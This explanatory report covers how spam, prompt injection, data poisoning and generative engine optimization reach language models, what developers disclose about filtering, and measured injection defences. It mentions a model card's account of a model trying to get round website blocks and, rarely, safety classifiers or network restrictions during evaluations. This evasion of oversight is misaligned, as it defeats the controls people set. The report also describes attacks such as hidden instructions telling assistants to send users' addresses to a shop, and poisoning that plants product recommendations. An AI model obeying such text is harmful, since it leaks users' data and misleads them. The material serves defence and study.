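# Anti-spam defences in language model training and retrieval, and the exclusion of flagged sites from training data

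## How web text reaches a language model and where spam enters

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. Much of the text these models use comes from the web, and it reaches them through training and retrieval. In training, a developer gathers web text in bulk (the training corpus) and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. In retrieval, a search system fetches web pages when a user asks a question and passes them to the trained model with the question.

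Anyone who can publish a page can try to use either route, and spammers, propagandists and marketers do. AI developers respond with filters, the bluntest of which excludes a whole website. A site that fails one filter may still pass another, so a filter's position along each route matters.

### Training

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and code for every stage in building a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, so readers can trace its training from start to finish.

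Collecting web text starts with a crawl, in which a program visits pages automatically and stores copies. The Olmo team took its web pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of such copies, using 104 snapshots reaching up to the end of December 2024. Software then extracted the text, keeping the sentences and removing code, menus and layout. Extraction determines what text later filters receive, and it also affects the finished model. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a comparison of ways to build a training corpus, put the output of three extraction methods through the same filters, and two of the methods beat the third by at least 2.5 points on the study's main benchmark score.

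Next, a blocklist filtered out addresses associated with spam and adult content. Simple rules removed documents that were too short, too long or heavily repetitive, or that contained common spam phrases, and a language filter kept only English. Together these steps cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. This drop doesn't measure how much spam the web holds, because the language filter also contributed to it. Removing copies and near-copies (deduplication) left 9.7 billion. The team then scored every document with a quality classifier, a small model that rates text, and used the scores to decide which documents to drop and which to repeat. About 3.15 billion web documents ended up in the final mix, roughly one in eighty of those at the start.

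Training then began with pretraining, the first and largest stage, which ran over nearly six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A much shorter stage on 100 billion selected tokens followed, and then fine-tuning, in which the model learns from chosen examples how to respond to people. Most open web text enters before fine-tuning, so spammers who want their text in the training data are mostly writing for the pretraining corpus.

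### Retrieval

Retrieval also begins with a crawl, but here the copies go into an index, the searchable store from which a search system picks pages. Nothing further happens until someone asks a question. According to Google's documentation for connecting its Gemini models to Google Search, the model then determines whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes one or more search queries, processes the results and returns an answer with citations.

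According to Google's guide for website owners, a question to its AI search features about a lawn full of weeds might set off parallel searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The ordinary ranking systems order the matching pages, and the AI system works from the pages they supply. An AI answer can show a page only if it is in the index and eligible to appear in normal results with a snippet of its text. The search engine's spam systems therefore help protect the AI features too, but spam they miss can also reach those features.

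A page that is missing from the search index can still reach the model through a visit prompted by a user's question. OpenAI's documentation lists four programs that visit web pages for ChatGPT and its models: GPTBot collects text that may be used in training, OAI-SearchBot supports search, OAI-AdsBot checks pages that advertisers submit as ads, and ChatGPT-User may visit a page in response to a user's question. Site owners can block GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot through robots.txt, a file that states which crawlers a site allows, but those rules may not apply to visits that a user triggers.

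### Spam, prompt injection, data poisoning and GEO

Four terms recur in this field, and writers often blur them.

Spam is content made to deceive users or to manipulate what a search or AI system shows. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers as well as rankings. Whether content is spam depends on its purpose, which a filter cannot observe and has to infer from signs such as hidden text or mass-produced pages.

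Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although its user did not give it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) divides the model's input into a trusted prompt, which the system's designer wrote, and untrusted data, such as a web page or a file. Both arrive as ordinary language in one input, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. An injection is "indirect" when the instruction is in material that the model fetched or received to read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) introduced this variant and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant and other systems.

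Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, distinguish attackers who want a future model to repeat certain claims or recommendations to its users from those who want to damage the model itself, for instance by making it produce nonsense on some topic. An early blog post, vgel.me's *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, predicted spam that isn't meant for human readers. The blogger added 100 copies of one planted answer to about 50,000 fine-tuning examples for GPT-2, a small older model, which then recommended a fictional app even in reply to unrelated questions.

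Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is the practice of writing or arranging web content so that AI answers mention or favour it. The term comes from *GEO* (2023), which reported that changes such as adding citations, quotations and statistics could raise a source's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. Visibility here means roughly how much of a document appears in the answer and in what position, as measured in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025). Such percentages should be read with care because, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out, most GEO studies keep the set of retrieved pages fixed. They test what happens after a page is retrieved and leave out the harder task of getting it retrieved.

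GEO is not always spam. Accurate statistics and proper citations may well make a page more useful to its readers. GEO becomes spam when the additions are fake, or when the page exists only to influence a model's answer.

| | Route | What the author wants | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Mainly retrieval; training if a crawl picks it up | Attention or sales that the content would not earn honestly | Until the search system demotes or drops the page; longer if the text enters a corpus |
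| Prompt injection | Mainly retrieval | Obedience to an instruction the user never gave | Usually one answer or session, though an action by the AI system can have lasting results |
| Data poisoning | Training | Different behaviour from a future model | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| GEO | Mainly retrieval | A mention, or a favourable one, in AI answers | As long as the page stays in the index and the system keeps selecting it |

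The same sentence can belong in more than one row. For example, a hidden instruction that works as prompt injection when a model retrieves the page is treated like any other text when the page is in a training corpus.

### One page, followed down both routes

Suppose a small home-repair site publishes an article about limescale with 900 words of ordinary, accurate advice. In one sentence, the site falsely claims that a government laboratory has certified its own descaling powder as safe for drinking-water pipes. Another line, in white text on a white background, contains an instruction for AI systems to recommend the powder over its rivals.

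On the training route, a blocklist first filters the page by its address alone. It removes the whole page, including the good advice, if the domain is listed, and otherwise lets the whole page through. Text extraction comes next and probably helps the hidden line, because it removes the colour along with the rest of the layout and leaves the line looking like any other sentence. Whether injected text is extracted depends heavily on where it is placed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) confirmed 15,387 injections on the live web and found about half of them in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display. An extractor that works on the page body would never pick those up.

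The length and repetition rules then apply to the whole document, and two short sentences barely change the figures for 900 words. A list of spam phrases might catch the false claim if it used stock sales language, but the claim reads like a plain statement of fact. Deduplication only reduces volume, so if the owner copies the article to fifty domains, the pipeline still keeps one copy. Olmo's pipeline also trims repeated passages inside documents, but only those of 500 bytes or more, which is longer than either sentence is likely to be. The quality classifier scores style and resemblance to good examples, and that score depends mostly on the 900 words. No step in the pipeline checks whether a laboratory certified the powder.

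Graf and colleagues tested a similar case. They took real pages from Common Crawl, replaced reader comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through extraction and the filters used for Olmo's corpus. When extraction captured the planted text, 5.5% of pages survived filtering, compared with 7.2% when the natural comments were left in place. The planted content had no significant effect on filtering. These percentages don't apply directly to the limescale page, where the sentence is in the owner's own article rather than in a comment on someone else's page. But the explanation probably does apply, since the filters assess each document's general quality and the planted text is only a small part of it.

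The odds of catching the hidden line are different on the retrieval route, because Google's spam policies list white text on a white background as a hiding technique, which gives a search spam system a specific sign to look for. If the system finds the line, the site may rank lower or disappear from results, and the sound advice is again lost along with the bad. If it misses the line, the 900 words help the spammer by making the page a good match for questions about limescale.

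A prompt-injection detector may then check the text for hidden instructions before the model processes it. A false claim contains no instructions, so even a perfect detector would not flag it.

The format in which a model receives a page partly determines whether it follows an injected instruction that gets this far. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages with injections, each in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of plain-text runs and in 1.1% of runs with the full HTML, where the markup shows that the text was hidden. This comparison makes HTML look somewhat safer than it is, since about a fifth of the HTML runs failed outright, mostly because the pages were too long for the model. A snapshot of the rendered page also gave 1.1%, with far fewer failures, which is better evidence that the structural cues themselves help. The experiment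 covered only summaries, not assistants that can act on a user's behalf.

To catch the certification claim, the system would have to compare the page with independent sources, which may not exist for an obscure descaling powder. The page's other, cruder manipulation is much easier to detect.

### Five meanings of "excluding a flagged site"

When someone says that an AI company excludes a flagged site, they could mean any of these:

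1. Not crawled. The developer's crawler never fetches the site. Older copies may still exist in Common Crawl, and other sites may have republished the text.
2. Removed from the corpus. A crawler has fetched the site, but the developer deletes its text before training. Olmo's address blocklist works this way.
3. Given less weight. The text stays available for training, but the model encounters it less often than better-rated text. In one example from the Olmo paper, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents drop out and the top 5% appear seven times. These scores attach to single documents, so one site can have pages at both ends.
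4. Removed from the index. The search system can no longer find the site, although a model may still have learned from it earlier, and a user's request may still send an assistant there directly.
5. Ranked lower. The site stays in the index but seldom comes high enough for the AI system to select it. An unusual question with few matching pages can bring it back.

The first three act on training and the last two on retrieval, and none of them implies another. OpenAI's crawler settings, for example, let a site owner refuse the training crawler, GPTBot, and admit the search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, or the reverse. (When a site admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, but that doesn't mean it filters the pages the same way for each.) These settings record the owner's wishes rather than a judgement about spam, but spam flags can also apply to search and training separately.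 A flag in a search system lowers the site in search results or removes it from them. It keeps the site out of a later model only if the developer also applies it to the crawl, the corpus or the weighting.

### Why timing matters

Corrections to retrieval can be quick. OpenAI says its search systems need about 24 hours to adjust after a site changes its robots.txt file. Once a search system drops the limescale page, new answers that rely on that system's results no longer use the page, and the model itself does not have to be changed.

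A trained model has no comparable entry to delete, because what it learned is spread across its internal numerical values. Graf and colleagues note that repairing a poisoned model may require retraining from scratch. In their experiments, fine-tuning on clean examples weakened a planted preference, more so in larger models. However, fine-tuning dilutes the preference without removing it, and someone has to notice the problem first.

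Retraining is slow and expensive even at modest scale. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their main 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, and cost about $2.75 million at market rates. This estimate excludes the research beforehand. The web text stopped at the end of 2024, so even the newest of it was almost a year old when the paper appeared in December 2025.

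Removing spam from a live page does not remove it from archived copies. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in the pages' HTML elements were gone, for reasons including expired listings and edited forms. Any copies that Common Crawl had taken the previous October still contain them. Other injections stay up. Among the pages with an archived copy from a year before that crawl, 65.8% already contained an injection. If a search engine flags the limescale site in March, its users benefit that month, but a language model benefits only if the flag reaches the training filters before the developer finalises the corpus. Otherwise, the developer's next chance to exclude the site is when training the next model.

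## What developers disclose about keeping spam and flagged sites out of training data

No developer has publicly confirmed that it uses flags from its search system to filter its next training corpus, and only developers can confirm this. OpenAI states that it filters spam out of its training data, and OpenAI and Meta have both described excluding whole sites, though not for spam. Filtering spam does not necessarily involve keeping a list of spam sites and updating it with those the company's search product catches, though people may assume it does.

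The evidence comes from companies' own help pages, crawler documentation, model cards (short documents released with a model) and the disclosures that two recent laws require. California's AB 2013, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data by January 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to exercise their rights.

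The EU template has no question about spam. Its section on data processing covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content, then ends with an optional box for anything else. OpenAI marked that box as not applicable in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), as did Anthropic in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5. Google left it empty in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. A summary that doesn't mention spam is therefore weak evidence that the company lets spam through.

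### Filtering spam text

The clearest statement is on an OpenAI help page, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. The version current in July 2026 still lists spam among the material OpenAI filters out before training, along with hate speech, adult content and sites that aggregate personal information. OpenAI doesn't define spam there, describe the filter, give the share of text it removes or say whether it acts on passages, pages or whole domains. The list refers to "sites" that aggregate personal information but only to "spam", which might mean that OpenAI treats the two differently, though the wording of a help page is weak evidence for that.

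The word "spam" does not appear in OpenAI's more formal documents. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it from Common Crawl, and writes that it filtered the material for quality and safety. In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI covers processing in one sentence, writing that it uses a variety of techniques to improve its models' performance and accuracy. Most likely, OpenAI is describing the same work at different levels of detail. It could also have changed its filters for one model without updating the help page, and an outsider would have no way of knowing.

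Anthropic describes its data filtering in general terms. Its *Model training notice* has a paragraph headed "Gathering and filtering training material" that covers only gathering. The notice also mentions removing repeated passages and respecting robots.txt. On its transparency hub, Anthropic reports that it cleaned the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 with methods "including deduplication and classification". Classification could include a spam detector or a quality classifier, but it could equally mean sorting text by language or removing dangerous material. In the EU summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking in its answer on illegal content, but most spam is legal, so the list may not cover it.

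Google lists quality filtering as a way to make its training data more reliable, and adds that preprocessing "may also involve filtering irrelevant or harmful content". Spam would fit under either kind of filtering. But "may" leaves open whether Google filtered such content for any particular model, and the one document covers a whole family, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Microsoft and DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory, disclose less. *Enforcement day is here!* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026), a review of the EU summaries, criticised Microsoft for writing that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content, since readers cannot tell whether it used them. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, quotes DeepSeek as saying it uses "technical methods" to acquire and filter public web data. This shows that DeepSeek filters the data, but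 not what it removes. The Stanford researchers gave DeepSeek no points for disclosing how it acquires data.

The California disclosures give some reason to be cautious about such statements. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston quotes Anthropic as putting its datasets at "billions of tokens" and argues that this is too low by a factor of at least ten thousand. Anthropic's own EU summary supports him, since it puts the text for Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion (ten thousand billion) tokens. Johnston still considers Anthropic's California disclosure perhaps the best among its peers. If a company can be this imprecise about a figure the law specifically requires, a passing reference to filtering is hard to rely on.

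In its client alert *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expects many developers to model their disclosures on those OpenAI and Anthropic posted. Developers have little legal reason to disclose more, because the California statute sets no specific penalty (Mondaq, *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*).

The EU summaries are an improvement on what came before. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) complained that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions in their model cards. The researchers behind AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* have since found 80 summaries, though they list 46 more models that they believe need one. They grade each from A+ to F, first for transparency and then for usefulness:

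| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft, MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

These grades concern training data in general, especially what copyright holders need, so a better grade doesn't mean a better account of spam filtering. But the template does allow developers to give detail. Pleias, which develops openly documented models, received A+ on both counts for one of its summaries.

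There is moderate evidence that developers filter spam text. OpenAI says it does, and the general language from Anthropic and Google is consistent with this. Every developer also has a motive, because training on junk wastes computing time and makes the model worse. The evidence includes no figure from a major commercial developer for how much spam its filters catch or miss.

### Dropping whole sites

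OpenAI documents two grounds for excluding whole sites. It excludes known sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data, and for GPT-6 Astra it also filtered out domains "recognized as persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright". It uses the US Trade Representative's Notorious Markets list, which names markets for counterfeit and pirated goods, as a signal for choosing those domains. OpenAI doesn't publish the list of domains it excludes, and the word "signal" suggests that OpenAI doesn't automatically remove every site on the government's list.

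A third practice shows that OpenAI can remove a site from data someone else has crawled. Where a dataset such as Common Crawl lists the domains it contains, OpenAI takes steps to apply those domains' opt-outs, including robots.txt rules addressed to GPTBot. OpenAI dates its crawled data from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, so blocking a site only from new crawls would leave up to thirteen years of earlier copies available for training. To exclude spam sites the same way, OpenAI would mostly need a list of them, but it hasn't said whether it keeps one.

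Meta described something closer to a general blocklist in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. It reported removing domains ranked as harmful under its own safety standards, along with known adult sites. Meta didn't explain which team made those rankings or whether spam counted towards them. The paper covers an older line of models, and Meta may filter data differently for its current Muse models.

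The wording about persistent infringement in OpenAI's summary closely follows the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Signatories commit not to crawl sites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright on a commercial scale. OpenAI and Anthropic state in their summaries that they have signed the Code. Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

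In reporting on this commitment, OpenAI says it applies its copyright filter to public datasets as well as to its own crawl. That goes beyond a promise about crawling, but the only list OpenAI names is American. Anthropic says it respects robots.txt, paywalls and password protection, but doesn't mention infringing sites.

Under the Code, a public body decides which sites qualify for exclusion and developers promise in writing to act on the decision, but no such body or promise exists for excluding spam. The Code's exclusions apply only to piracy, so they would not affect the limescale site from the previous section as long as its owner wrote the articles himself.

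Outsiders also have no good way to check whether a given site is in the training data. The EU template requires developers to list the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained when the template appeared. Yet when AI Accountability Lab reviewed the summaries in August 2026, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. In the GPT-6 Astra summary a month later, OpenAI again gave categories, such as patent repositories and government resources. Even full compliance would only partly help, because a list of the largest sources would seldom include a small spam site, so its absence wouldn't show that the developer had blocked it.

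One list of named sites became public by accident. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on a spreadsheet from Surge AI, a company that hires people to write and rate examples for AI training. The spreadsheet listed over 120 sites that contractors could use while working on Anthropic's Claude, and more than 50, including The New York Times and Reddit, that they had to avoid. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the file was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out. Anthropic said it had not known about the list.

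The leaked Surge list guided contractors during fine-tuning, so a site it barred could still have been in the pretraining corpus. Its best-known entries aren't spam sites, and legal caution is a more plausible reason for barring them than spam filtering, given that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The list shows that a contractor can set site-level rules for part of a model's training without the developer's knowledge, in which case those rules would not appear in the developer's own documents.

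Authors can also ask developers to exclude single documents. A canary string is a long, unique sequence of characters that the creators of a test put in its files so that developers can find and delete every file that contains it. Compliance is voluntary. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that its training data had inadvertently included portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks with a canary string in its files. It therefore left BIG-bench out of its reported results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention canary strings in the EU summaries for their recent models. Canary strings would do little against spam, since spammers who want their pages in the corpus have no reason to add them.

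There is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI, at least, excludes whole sites because of personal data or piracy. The evidence that developers exclude sites for spam is indirect. They have the tools to do so and already use them for other purposes.

### From a search flag to a training filter

A recent search flag could affect the next training corpus, because the gap between crawl and release can be much shorter than it was for Olmo. OpenAI crawled pages for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026 and released the model in Europe on 3 September. Anthropic gives July 2026 as the end of its crawl for Claude Opus 5, which came out that month. A flag from early spring could in principle have affected either corpus.

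The crawlers show how closely each company ties the two routes together.

| Developer | Collects pages for training | Collects pages for search |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot |
| Google | Google's ordinary crawlers, subject to the Google-Extended opt-out | Google's ordinary crawlers |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta-ExternalAgent can also index pages |

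Anthropic described its three web crawlers in February 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* (2026). One of them, Claude-User, fetches pages when they are needed to answer a user's question. PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* explains that a site that blocks ClaudeBot stays open to Claude-User. Meta describes a single crawler that gathers pages for "training foundation AI models or improving products by indexing content directly".

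Sharing a crawler makes it easier for both teams to share flags, because they can refer to the same stored page, but it doesn't show that they do. Separate crawlers don't rule out sharing flags either, especially at OpenAI, where one crawl may still serve both purposes.

Some developers may never learn that a search provider has flagged a site as spam. Anthropic says it obtains content from outside web search providers when it develops or runs features such as web search. If a provider has dropped a site for spam, Anthropic gets results without that site, and would have nothing to pass on to its training team unless the provider also supplied a list of removed sites.

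Anthropic lists user inputs and outputs "flagged for violating our Usage Policy" among its sources of training data. This flag applies to conversations, not sites, but it shows that flagged material is not always excluded. A developer might want examples of spam to train a model to recognise it.

Google seems the most likely to use spam judgements from search to clean its training data. It has run a web search engine for decades, its spam systems judge sites continually, and its crawlers serve both search and training, so reusing those judgements would take little extra work. Microsoft, which owns Bing and trains its own models, could do the same. But this reasoning rests only on what the companies are able to do, and testimony from inside Google shows that one division's exclusions don't always apply in another.

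That testimony came from Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, at a court hearing in Washington. According to The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs*, publishers' refusals of AI training had removed 80 billion tokens from DeepMind's data. The refusals applied only to DeepMind, which trains Gemini, and the search division could still use the same pages for its own AI systems. However, Google says its Google-Extended control covers both the training of Gemini models and retrieval in the Gemini app, where a site's content is used to ground answers. So an owner's refusal carries over to some Google systems and not to others, depending on company policy. There's no obvious reason to expect spam flags to carry over automatically.

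A training team might also have reasons not to use search engines' spam flags. Search engines penalise some behaviour that has nothing to do with the quality of a site's writing. A site that buys links to improve its ranking breaks the rules, but its articles may be accurate and well written, and a model could learn from them without harm. A propaganda site, meanwhile, might follow every technical rule and never be flagged. A team that excluded every flagged site would therefore lose some good text and keep some bad, and a site flagged by mistake would be both penalised in search and left out of the training data. The team could still use the flags as one input to a quality score, which would be even harder for an outsider to detect.

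Companies could in principle get spam flags from each other too. In September 2025, the judge in United States v. Google, who had earlier found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. The final judgment requires Google to provide a one-time copy of certain index data, including a spam score for each page and the dates when Google first saw and last crawled it. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data sharing during the appeal.

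The order is meant to help rivals build search engines. A recipient that also trains models would still have to decide to use the scores on its corpus, and a single copy would quickly become less useful as spammers moved to new domains. The judgment establishes that Google keeps spam scores for individual pages in a form it can hand over. Google has not disclosed whether its own model builders receive them.

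## What developers disclose about detecting prompt injection and manipulated search results

Developers disclose more about prompt injection than about spam in training data. Anthropic publishes how often test attacks succeed against its models, and OpenAI and Microsoft have described some of their defences. Developers have said much less about a simpler way to manipulate an AI answer, in which someone publishes a misleading page and waits for a search system to retrieve it. Google bans this practice in its search results but hasn't explained how it will detect violations.

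Part of the reason may be that prompt injection is easier to test. A program can check whether an assistant sent an email that its user never asked for. It's harder to check whether an assistant recommended a product because of a misleading page, since it might have recommended the product anyway.

### One retrieved page and the defences it meets

Suppose the owner of the limescale page from the first section keeps his false certification claim and adds an instruction to the hidden line for assistants to send their users' names and addresses to his shop. Someone then asks an assistant that can browse and shop to find out how to clear limescale and buy whatever they need. The defences below come from several companies' products, and any one assistant may lack some of them.

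An assistant's software can check a page's address against a list before opening the page. OpenAI offered a strict version of this in June 2025, when it gave its coding assistant Codex internet access. Willison reported in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a collection from his software blog, that access was off by default. Users who turned it on could restrict Codex to an allowlist of the only domains it may contact. One ready-made allowlist had 71 domains, mostly for downloading software packages.

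An allowlist keeps out the limescale site even if nobody has flagged it. But a general shopping assistant can't rely on one, because its users expect it to visit sites that no one listed in advance. It needs a blocklist instead, which stops this page only if someone has already flagged its domain.

Both kinds of list also depend on every request passing through the check, so a site-level block can fail because of the assistant as well as the spammer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports several cases in which the model tried to get around a block on certain websites during evaluations, for instance by looking for copies elsewhere. Anthropic saw attempts to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

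If the domain is on no list, the assistant fetches the page. Software can then remove text that a human visitor wouldn't see, by comparing the text's colour, size and position with what a browser would display. The model can also be given a screenshot, which wouldn't show the white line on the limescale page. Anthropic's browser tests include attacks that Claude sees in screenshots as well as attacks in page text. Either method leaves the certification claim in place, because the owner printed it in visible type. Removing all invisible text would also lose some legitimate content, which is why Google exempts collapsible sections and text for screen readers from its rule against hidden text.

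Next, a classifier can scan what remains. Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products. They inspect tool results, which are what web pages, files or other programs return to the model, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a comparable product, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. If the hidden line is still there, a classifier has a good chance of catching it because the line addresses AI systems and asks for personal data. The certification claim passes because it contains no instruction. A classifier might also flag a security article that quotes an injection as an example. Anthropic's tables of injection results don't show how often its probes flag harmless pages.

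Microsoft also marks untrusted text, a technique it calls spotlighting. The system might enclose a retrieved page between special markers or put an unusual character between its words. The trusted prompt includes an instruction to read the marked text as information and never to follow commands in it. Spotlighting doesn't remove any text, so its effectiveness depends on how reliably the model follows that instruction. On the limescale page, it correctly labels the certification claim as text from a website, but this doesn't help the model judge whether the claim is true.

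Developers can also train the model to resist planted instructions. They build practice tasks in which a page or email contains one, and reward the model for ignoring it and finishing the user's task. Around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Anthropic described training Claude this way on simulated web content. A well-trained model might ignore the hidden line even when every earlier check has missed it, but it could still recommend the powder because of the laboratory's certification.

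The remaining defences act after the model has read the page. Suppose the model follows the hidden line and prepares to send the user's address to the shop. Some Anthropic products offer an "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls (requests by the model to run a program or submit something). Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both layers, one on data coming in and one on actions going out. How much this helps depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. If each missed 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% would get past both. If the same cleverly written pages got past both, the figure could be close to 5%.

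OpenAI's equivalent is Safe Url, according to the trade site Blockchain News. It detects when ChatGPT is about to send sensitive conversation data to an outside party. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it would send and asks them to confirm, or blocks the transfer. This would protect someone who had only asked for cleaning advice. But the user in this example asked the assistant to buy something, and buying normally involves sending a name and address to a shop, so they might well confirm the transfer.

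Filters can also restrict the links in an assistant's answer. A web address can carry private information to whoever runs the server, so a malicious link may leak data when someone clicks it. In 2025, Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, showed only links to approved internal destinations. Willison reported that security researchers got past both this filter and Copilot's injection classifiers, and that Microsoft released a fix. A shopping assistant couldn't use such a narrow filter because it has to link to outside shops.

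An assistant with these defences may discard the hidden line and keep the user's address private, but still tell the user that a government laboratory certified the powder. The defences check for instructions and dangerous actions, and the certification claim is neither an instruction nor a dangerous action.

### Self-reported injection rates

Anthropic self-reports the success rates for Claude Opus 5 in its July 2026 system card, although Gray Swan, an outside security firm, supplied the attacking software for some tests and helped build one of the benchmarks. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking on, so it reasons at length before acting.

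| Setting | Attempts | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing, 129 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios | 0% of attempts; no scenarios (auto mode) |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 scenarios (probes) |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts; 1 scenario (probes) |
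| Mixed tasks, including coding and tool use, 28 scenarios | 1 | 0.2% chance of success | Not tested |
| The same mixed tasks | 15 | 2.0% chance of success | Not tested |

Attacks that rarely succeed on a single attempt can still succeed in many scenarios if the attacker keeps trying. In the coding test, about 45 of the attacker's 8,000 attempts succeeded, but those successes came from 13 of the 40 scenarios, or almost a third. With probes on, the attacker succeeded in a tenth of the scenarios.

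The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, and that repeated attempts help mainly in the easier ones.

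The table's most striking figure is the zero for browsing with auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented it as a possible solution to the problem, but noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) considers prevention impossible in the general case but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

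Schneier's reading fits the evidence better. Even if attacks could succeed in 2.3% of all similar scenarios, a random sample of 129 would include none of the vulnerable ones about one time in twenty. That calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones tested, and attackers have reason to try different ones. The zero result also applies only to Anthropic's strongest configuration. All sessions of Claude Cowork, the product tested, have probes, but not all use auto mode. Anthropic did not include the probes-only setting in the browsing test, so the table has no figure for users who rely on it.

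Without safeguards, Claude Opus 5 failed in 11 of the 129 browsing scenarios, still far fewer than the 81 that Claude Opus 4.8 failed. But newer or more capable models don't always resist better. Claude Mythos 5 let through 29.7% of prompt injection attempts during browsing without safeguards, while Claude Sonnet 5 let through 0.93%. Both rates dropped to zero with auto mode, so at least for browsing, the software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model.

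Safeguards also vary widely in effectiveness. In Anthropic's browser tests from the time of Opus 4.5, with 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone. The company's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Saying that a product has injection safeguards is therefore not very informative without a measured attack success rate.

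Comparing results across system cards is less reliable than comparing them within a single test. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, never succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Opus 4.8, a later model, 7.03% of attempts in coding succeeded without safeguards. The percentages alone can't show whether Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable or the attacks had become stronger.

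Anthropic tested other companies' models on the mixed tasks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran without added safeguards, while the rivals ran in their publicly available form, which may include safeguards. If anything, that difference should have favoured the rivals, but the measurements still come from a competitor.

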